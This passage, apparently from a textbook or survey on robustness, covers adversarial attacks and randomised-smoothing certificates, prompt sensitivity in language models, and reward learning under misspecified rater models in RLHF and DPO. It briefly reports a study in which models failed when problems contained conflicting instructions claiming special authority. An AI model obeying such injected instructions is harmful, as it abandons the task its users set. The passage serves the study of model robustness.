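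### Attacks and certificates

Average accuracy can be high even if a tiny change to almost any input would cause an error. A network's margin at a given input, r*, is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the network's answer. An *attack* is a program that searches for such a change, much as adversarial training does. If it finds one of size r, then r* is at most r, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed.

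A certificate gives a lower bound on r* by proving that no change below some size alters the answer. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, an attack changes 400 of the answers within a stated limit, and certificates prove that no change within that limit can alter the answers for 350 of the images. The network's accuracy on these images under the worst changes within the limit then lies between 35 and 60 percent. Running the attack for longer or finding better proofs can only narrow this range, by lowering the upper figure or raising the lower one, respectively.

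The gap between the two matters because failed attacks have often made networks seem more robust than they were. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had withstood the known ones. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds that finding the best possible attack on a given classifier is generally intractable. Some programs calculate r* exactly, but by 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Other methods either prove that an answer is safe or are inconclusive.

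### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network's interior. A program makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

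Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the network classifies 99 percent of the noisy copies as "cat" and the other 1 percent as "dog". An adversary changes the image by r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The distribution of noisy copies moves by r and keeps its shape. The certificate has to show that "cat" remains the most common label however the network classifies other images.

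Moving the cloud makes copies ahead of it more likely and copies behind it less likely. The ratio of new to old probability density depends only on how far ahead a copy lies, and it grows steadily in that direction. The most harmful network consistent with the 99 percent therefore answers "cat" for everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and "dog" for everything beyond it. Before the change, 99 percent of the noise falls short of the boundary, so the boundary must be

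σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163

from the image. After the change it is only 1.163 − r away, and the probability of "cat" is Φ((1.163 − r)/0.5). This stays above one half as long as r is below 1.163.

With more than two classes, let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. By the same argument, a change of size r can lower the first to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) at worst and raise the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ) at most. The two are equal at

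R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

so no smaller change can alter the answer. For 0.99 and 0.01 the radius R is 1.16. For 0.7 and 0.3 it is only 0.26. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the network with the flat boundary might be the real one.

A radius of 1.16 is small for an image. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The added noise has a total size of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194, over 160 times the certified radius. Nobody would notice if every pixel became brighter by one step out of 255, but that change has size 1.52, which exceeds the certified radius. The smoothed classifier may well give the same answer for the brighter image, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Rotations and fog usually change an image by far more than 1.16.

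*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, which need other kinds of noise.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. This guarantee is not entirely certain, because a program has to estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the sample only shows that p_A is probably above 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the largest radius they could certify is about 1.9. With fewer copies, the program sometimes gives no answer, and an adversary can make this happen more often with changes slightly smaller than R.

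Protection also costs accuracy, because a network that has to cope with heavy noise loses detail.

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These are ImageNet results with a ResNet-50, which reaches about 76 percent without smoothing.

Protection against small worst-case changes may not help with ordinary variation in images either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on classification, segmentation and question answering with difficult natural images. Adversarially trained versions did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

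### Same question, different wording

Testers of language models keep the task the same and change the wording, layout, numbers or surrounding text. Early tests found large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could change performance by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. It also describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording changed the models' ranking.

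Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. If a program accepts only the letter B, it marks a model wrong for writing out the text of option B instead. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. It traced much of the apparent sensitivity to this rigid scoring and concluded that modern models are more robust than people had believed. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separately reports how much the layout changes a model's accuracy and how much it changes the share of answers that a program can read. Across 140,000 answers from four models, sensitivity to layout still differed sharply between models.

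A system's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Rewording the questions changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the systems are robust if the target is accuracy but not if it is the individual diagnosis, which is what matters to a patient. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Some had better average accuracy than others but changed their verdicts more often when the instruction was reworded.

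Measured sensitivity also depends on the number of rewordings tried. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports the share of questions on which one rewording makes a model fail and the share on which at least one of five does. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of causing an error, the first share would be 5 percent and the second 23 percent. The second is closer to a worst case, though five rewordings are a tiny fraction of the ways to ask a question.

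Results for leading models from late 2025 look steadier. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories about a user, reworded 50 of its cases. In one kind of test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36 to 34 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68 to 76. In another, GPT-5.2 stayed at 52 percent. Each case accounts for two percentage points, so these figures rule out large effects but not moderate ones. They are also averages, so changes in opposite directions on individual cases may cancel out.

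### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, contains 50 versions of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with new names and numbers in each version. All 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the paper concludes that the models do not really reason. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) puts the effect of new numbers at about 4 percent.

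Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of these models, all with published parameters. Fifty versions of one problem carry much less information than fifty separate problems, and once the analysis accounted for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer.

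These results weaken the original claim but do not show that the drop is zero. A score of 85 percent on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a test of a single model could easily miss a real drop of 4 points. The agreement among 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 problems. Długosz and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

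Adding an irrelevant sentence does more damage. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests why by varying the sentence's content. In a problem about buying apples, the sentence might mention that 5 of them are small, which looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. With step-by-step reasoning, a sentence that used the same number in a purely descriptive way lowered accuracy by 5 points, and one that looked relevant lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the damage came from numbers the model might try to use, not from the extra length. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows OpenAI's reasoning model o3 using such a number in one conversation, which proves that this can happen but not how often.

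Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, measures something close to a margin. She expanded 100 problems into 4,473 tests by applying seven kinds of change, most at five levels of severity. A model's *collapse point* is the lowest level of severity at which its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. For example, a model that solves 95 percent of the unchanged problems collapses when it solves fewer than 76 percent of the changed ones.

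The four models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models performed well despite rewording, spelling errors and new layouts. GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the problem contained extra material, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. The performance of all four collapsed when the text included instructions that conflicted with the task, ranging from mild suggestions to commands presented as having special authority. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

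For most kinds of change, Golsefid measures severity by the share of characters that differ from the original, with separate thresholds for each kind. Level 3 of rewording therefore does not represent the same distance from the original as level 3 of added text. This means collapse points can be used to compare models under the same kind of change, but not to compare the effects of different kinds of change on one model.

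It is hard to say how much newer models have improved. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison, limited to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which sensitivity to format fell with capability but did not disappear. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the tools they have. The 76-point swings of 2024 and the small changes in PersistBench come from different tasks and scoring, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

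### Leaked questions and the choice of changes

All these measurements need a baseline score that memorisation hasn't inflated, but published test questions often end up in training data. Machine-learning researchers call this data contamination, but it is unrelated to Huber's contamination model, so *leakage* is a clearer word here. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of a certain kind of problem and has also memorised the answers to 30 percent of the test. It will score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86 percent on the original test and 80 percent on new versions whose answers it hasn't memorised. A tester will record a drop of 6 points, although the model is no worse at solving the new problems than the old ones.

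GSM-Symbolic was built because of worry about leakage. A model may score lower on its new versions because it memorised the original answers, because it is sensitive to the numbers, or because the arithmetic is harder, and testers cannot tell which from the drop alone. The new versions are also public, so later models may have trained on them, which would shrink the measured drop without making the models more robust. Testers can avoid this by writing new questions for both the original and the changed version and keeping them private until the test.

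The changes must also preserve the correct answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had one language model reword 285 questions and two others independently check that each new version kept the meaning and constraints, was in natural English and really changed the wording. They accepted 262. If the 23 rejected questions had stayed in, faulty rewording could have changed up to 8 percent of the answers. The paper notes that its result covers only the rewordings it tested, so other wordings could still have an effect.

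Testers also have to choose which changes to include because, as *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes, nobody has a formal description of every possible corruption. Their choice can favour particular models. ImageNet-A, for example, contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. When Taori and colleagues plotted their models on it, the line bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply with accuracy among the more accurate ones. The bend comes from using ResNet-50 to select the photographs, so selecting them with a different network would have moved it.

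## Reward learning with a wrong model of human behaviour

Most deep networks have no explicit assumed model, but a network that infers what people want needs one. Suppose someone picks the longer of two answers. She may value length, she may have misread the short answer, or she may be a contrarian who always picks what she likes less. Her choice fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires an assumption about how people choose.

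*Reward learning* uses a person's behaviour to infer their *reward function*, which assigns a value to each outcome according to how much the person values it. The assumed model is a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns values into choices. The mismatch is the difference between this rule and how people really choose, and the performance measure is how close the inferred reward function is to the true one.

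### The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry models

The usual behavioural model is noisy rationality. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses option a with a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the value of the option, including later rewards that follow from it. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. (Researchers call β the temperature, although a high β means little noise.)

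With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and r_A and r_B are their values. For β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank language models.

Developers use the same formula to train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages. Developers first train the model on example answers. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the *reward model* learns to score answers from these comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model to earn high scores, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving too far from the first stage. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the reward model's loss is

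−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This is the negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice under Bradley-Terry. The reward model may have billions of parameters that nobody can interpret, but its loss is derived from an exact model of how raters choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

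The Bradley-Terry model already allows for a lot of error by the raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from this model, and 33.6 percent of them differed from the labels of a noiseless rater. The paper's scaling trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit. More data can average out this noise because the assumed model describes it exactly. Errors that the model does not describe are harder to deal with.

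### Easy and hard comparisons

Suppose developers can improve an answer in two ways. A clearer layout is worth 0.5, and raters notice it easily, so their β is 2. Correcting a calculation mistake is worth 1.0, but raters find the correction hard to check, so their β is 0.5. The learner assumes β = 1 for both.

| | Clearer layout | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in value | 0.5 | 1.0 |
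| Raters' β | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raters who choose the better answer | 73% | 62% |
| Difference inferred with β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner correctly infers that both changes are improvements, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Developers who have time for only one would choose the layout and gain 0.5 instead of 1.0. Collecting more comparisons would make the learner more certain of this ranking.

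The reversal occurs because β differs between the comparisons. If β were 2 for both, the learner would infer 1.0 and 2.0, which are twice the true values but in the right order. Random mistakes at a constant rate also preserve the order. If raters had a β of 1 and accidentally pressed the wrong button 20 percent of the time, the learner would infer 0.30 and 0.57.

### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives general results on which errors a behavioural model tolerates. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a policy, usually in a Markov decision process.

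Let g be the rule by which a person really turns a reward function into a policy, and let f be the rule that the learner assumes. A person with the true reward function R* then follows the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R_h that would explain this policy if f were right:

f(R_h) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model of human behaviour, f, robust to misspecification with the true model, g, if every reward function that explains the observed behaviour under f is equivalent to the true reward function. They also require that f lead to an equivalent reward function when f is correct, that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f, and that f and g differ.

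Under the weaker of two standards of equivalence, R_h and R* must have the same best policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order. In the example, the developers could make both improvements, only the correction, only the new layout, or neither. These policies are truly worth 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, but the learner values them at 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 0. The learner's values meet the weaker standard because making both improvements is still best, but they fail the stricter one because they rank the new layout above the correction.

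The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whenever the person's most likely actions are the best ones, whatever the exact probabilities. It meets the stricter standard only if the only error is the value of a single β shared by all the person's decisions, which rules out the mixture of easy and hard comparisons. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error under either standard. A third common model, *maximal causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. It meets the stricter standard only if the only error is the size of the bonus.

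A systematic bias can violate even the condition for the weaker standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Suppose a cautious, correct answer is worth 0.5 more than a confident, wrong one, but raters with a β of 1 add 0.8 to the value of any answer that sounds confident. They then choose the wrong answer 57 percent of the time, and the learner assigns it a reward 0.3 higher than that of the correct answer.

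None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discount result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rather arbitrarily. But their two standards do not distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a terrible one, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount would lead to similar policies.

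### Small errors with large effects

Two years later, Skalse and Abate tested that presumption in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which replaces equivalence with a distance between reward functions called STARC. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to length 1, and halve the ordinary distance between the results. STARC ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, so a learner whose error may reach 0.5 guarantees very little.

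For any error in the discount, however small, the guaranteed accuracy of the standard models is no better than 0.5. A simple case shows why. A person can refuse an offer and get nothing, or accept it and receive a reward a now and b one step later. She discounts the later reward by 0.9, and her behaviour reveals that the whole offer is worth 1 to her. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 looks for rewards that satisfy

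a + 0.95b = 1.

One solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the offer worth 1 under either discount. Another is a = −94 and b = 100, which makes the offer worth −94 + 90 = −4 under the person's real discount. A planner who used these inferred rewards with the right discount would therefore refuse an offer that the person wants. If the assumed discount were 0.901, the learner could make the same mistake with a = −9,009 and b = 10,000. A smaller error in the discount requires larger rewards to cause a reversal, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

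Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right and ends up directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, moving right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

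A third result concerns small changes in the observed behaviour. If a behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, some pairs of reward functions lead to almost the same policy but rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, raters with a β of 1 choose A over B 50.5 percent of the time if A is better by 0.02, and 49.5 percent of the time if B is better by the same amount. Excluding very small reward functions does not rule out such pairs, because adding the same large number to every reward makes the function larger without changing any choice.

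Confusing A and B does little harm if they are almost equal. But raters also choose A 50.5 percent of the time if A is better by 1.0 and the comparison is so hard that β is 0.02. The data do not show which case applies.

### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by parameters θ and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the mismatch between the person's real policy and the assumed one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

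Even so, the paper's first theorem shows that in any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any dataset, some human policy arbitrarily close to the assumed one makes the learner's squared error more than half the largest possible. In the paper's illustration, actions and θ both lie between 0 and 1, and a high θ favours high actions. The learner sees the action 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But people whose θ is almost 0 are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is so narrow that it holds only 0.1 percent of their choices, the divergence between their policy and the assumed one is about 0.02.

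This is Owhadi and colleagues' brittleness construction with a spike instead of a gap. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the spike has to be exactly where the data fall.

Their second theorem rules it out by assuming that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. If θ also has a unique best value, the expected squared error is at most

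(2/c) × the average divergence over the states the person visits.

Dividing the divergence by four therefore at least halves the upper bound on the distance between the inferred and the true θ. A spike that appears only for certain values of θ violates the assumption. Some ordinary situations also violate it. Hong and colleagues show this with a small navigation task in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

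They also ran experiments in three grid worlds, where a simulated person could go past squares of lava to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In both settings, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward.

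In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten players, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player to this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

### Why the two analyses differ

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward function, which most real problems lack, and for not establishing when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. Multiplying all rewards by ten can give a distant reward function that ranks policies the same way, and two reward functions with very small values can be close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

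The first criticism explains most of the disagreement. In the offer example, the learner had one equation and two unknowns, so it could infer very large rewards that cancelled out. If b is known to be 10, this can no longer happen. The true value of a is then 1 − 9 = −8, and the learner infers 1 − 9.5 = −8.5. With an assumed discount of 0.925 it would infer −8.25, so halving the error in the discount halves the error in the reward. Each experiment by Hong and colleagues likewise had a single unknown number, which the learner searched for in a limited range.

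Skalse and Abate accept that their definition describes the worst case and that some of their negative results may disappear if the learner can rule out unusual reward functions. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose a = 1 and b = 0 in the offer example. Neither analysis answers the empirical questions of whether a large reward model has a similar preference and whether that preference suits human values.

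The favourable theorem also allows the reversal in the layout example. Suppose both differences in value are known to lie between −2 and 2. For the corrected calculation, the log-concavity assumption then holds with c = 0.05 and the divergence is 0.028, so the theorem allows an error of about 1.1 in the inferred difference. The actual error is only 0.5, but the layout has an equal error in the other direction, and together they reverse the order. A limit on the error guarantees the correct ranking only if the true differences are large enough.

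One way to reduce the mismatch is to learn the behavioural model from data along with the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of behavioural model and reward will always find some degenerate solutions. For example, a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues learned the model and the reward in separate steps, but met serious practical difficulties. Adding known human biases by hand has worked better. Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

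### When no scores fit the choices

The Bradley-Terry model cannot describe preferences that form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can form cycles because different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a reward model in such cases learns the scores with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real choice probabilities. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often raters compared it. These weights affect the result if Bradley-Terry is wrong, but make no difference in the long run if it is correct.

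Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If they almost never compare C with A, the reward model scores A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. It then predicts that 84 percent of raters will prefer A to C, although only 30 percent do. The developers' choice of pairs changed the result, even though the raters were the same in both cases.

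A limited network can cause the same problem even if the raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. It treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before this training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can learn only rewards that the language model can express in this way. If the true reward is not one of these, DPO also finds a closest fit that depends on how often each pair of answers is compared.

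### When raters disagree

The standard loss also assumes that all raters have the same preferences. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, rather than comparisons of two.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common remedy is to give each rater a separate β. This helps if some raters are careless. But each rater's β stays fixed across contexts, as the review notes, so this remedy would not help in the layout example, where the same raters were reliable on one comparison and unreliable on the other.

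*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and the likely correct labels, then uses these estimates to control how strongly each comparison affects training. The paper reports better alignment for models of up to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, only one of which identifies individual raters. Methods like this have trouble with shared biases. If most raters prefer answers that sound confident, they will agree with each other, and the few who check the facts will look unreliable.

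*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that raters can disagree because questions are ambiguous or their values differ, so disagreement may not be an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have no preference until someone asks them for one, so their answers carry no information about what they want.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Several new training methods weaken the assumptions about raters. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) treats the *link function*, the curve that turns differences in reward into choice probabilities, as unknown. Its method converges to the best policy without assuming that the curve is Bradley-Terry's σ. But it still uses one curve for all comparisons, and in the layout example the easy and hard comparisons follow different curves.

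In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use two assumed models, one of the raters' preferences and one of the *reference policy* that produced the answers. With enough data, their method gives the right result if either model is correct, and they report that it outperformed existing methods in practice. The method is especially useful to developers who generated the answers with their own language model, because they can calculate the reference policy's probabilities exactly.

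*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies Huber's contamination model to preference data. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels have the winner and loser swapped, and uses the influence function to measure the effect of these swaps. It cites reports that more than 25 percent of the feedback in Anthropic's widely used public dataset, HH-RLHF, is inconsistent.

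Let p be the probability that the trained model gives to a recorded label. Under DPO, the label's influence on the parameters is proportional to 1 − p. A swapped label with p near 0 therefore has nearly full influence, like a distant reading under Huber's estimator. Fujisawa and colleagues want a *redescending* loss, under which the influence falls back to zero for extreme errors. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the DPO influence by p^γ, where γ is a positive number chosen by the developers. The table uses γ = 1.

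| Probability the model gives to the label | Pull under DPO | Pull under Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Labels with a very low p are probably swapped, so the same probabilities can help to find mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues report that Hölder-DPO accurately detected swapped labels in datasets where they knew which labels were swapped. When they removed the suspicious labels from HH-RLHF, alignment improved significantly under several training methods.

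A method can be usefully robust without redescending influence. R-DPO, an earlier variant of DPO, lacks this property. With 20 percent of labels swapped, it gives an almost impossible label a pull of 1.33, more than DPO does. But if the swaps are random and the developers know their rate, R-DPO's loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels, so the errors cancel out in large datasets. This requires knowing the rate. Hölder-DPO relies instead on the assumption that a correct model would give swapped labels almost no probability.

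That second assumption fails for close or difficult comparisons. In the layout example, 38 percent of raters preferred the answer with the wrong calculation, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would not give those labels a low probability. Hölder-DPO can also treat a minority preference as an error. If 5 percent of raters consistently want shorter answers and the model has learned the majority's preference, the minority's labels have a low p and lose most of their influence, just as swapped labels would.

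## Errors outside the assumed set

Every guarantee so far, including Hölder-DPO's protection against swapped labels, depends on an assumption about which errors can occur. The haulage company's certificate covers price distributions within a chosen radius, and the small-gain condition covers plants whose error stays below a chosen weight. A designer who replaces an assumed model with an uncertainty set is still making an assumption about reality, even if she widens the set.

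This regress does not refute the definition of robustness, because the definition is conditional. The claim that the anti-lock car stops within 35 m at every friction from 0.6 to 0.8 is still true when the road is icy. The regress only undermines the further conclusion that the car will not hit the obstacle, which also assumes that the friction lies in that range.

Assuming that the true value lies within a set is much weaker than assuming one exact value. If friction across roads is normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it is almost never exactly 0.7, but it lies between 0.6 and 0.8 on about 95 percent of roads. The normal distribution is itself an assumption. Only a set that contains every possibility would avoid further assumptions, but then there is usually nothing useful left to prove. For example, if the set includes zero friction, we can't prove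 that a car will stop.

If the system stays the same, widening the assumed set of errors can only weaken the assumption. But designers usually change the system to suit the wider set, and the new system may perform worse than the old one on errors outside it. Bode's integral implies a similar trade-off in feedback loops, where reducing sensitivity at some frequencies increases it at others.

### Highly optimised tolerance

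Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe how optimisation can create such a weakness. They model a forest as a 32 by 32 grid in which each cell is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one cell and burns any tree there, along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average fraction of cells that still hold a tree after the spark.

If trees grow at random on a large grid, the yield peaks when they fill about 59 percent of the cells. Beyond that density, most trees belong to one connected cluster that a single spark can destroy. A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield by arranging the empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, placing each where it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 90 percent. The resulting forest had small, well-separated groups of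 trees where sparks were common and large groups where they were rare.

A simpler forest shows how much harm this does. Suppose 1,000 trees stand in a row, 99 percent of sparks land in the left half, and the planner can cut 11 firebreaks. To minimize the expected loss, the planner uses ten firebreaks to divide the left half into 11 equal sections and one to separate the two halves, which leaves the right half as a single section of 500 trees. The table gives the average number of trees lost per spark.

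| Firebreaks | 99% of sparks on the left | Sparks equally likely everywhere | All sparks on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 50 | 273 | 500 |
| Evenly spaced | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The optimised forest is better only if fewer than one spark in twelve lands on the right. It is also more sensitive to a flaw in its construction. If a tree grows in the break between the two halves, fire can cross, and the average loss rises from 50 to 95. In the evenly spaced forest, one such tree raises the loss from 83 to 111 at most.

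Carlson and Doyle found two weaknesses in forests optimised for concentrated sparks. When sparks fell evenly over the whole grid, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak also let fire through to the next group of trees. Randomly planted forests had neither problem, but their yields were much lower. As a remedy, they describe leaving more cells empty and accepting some loss of yield.

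They stress that the model does not represent real forestry, but they see the same pattern in engineering and biology. The Internet, for example, keeps working when a router fails but is vulnerable to bugs in its software. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that an organism may survive large changes in its environment and still die when microscopic pathogens damage the mechanism that regulates its response. These are analogies, and the model proves only that optimising against known hazards can create new weaknesses. The size of those weaknesses depends on how much the planner relied on detailed knowledge. A planner who expected sparks everywhere would have chosen the evenly spaced breaks.

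### Networks trained against one kind of change

Researchers can directly test the effect of errors outside the assumed set by training a neural network against one kind of change and attacking it with another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, did this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. They limited the change to each pixel, the total change over all pixels, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network still classified correctly under the strongest of several attacks.

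| Trained against | Unchanged images | Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Total change up to 10 | Root of summed squares up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Change to each pixel | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Total change | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| Summed squares | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

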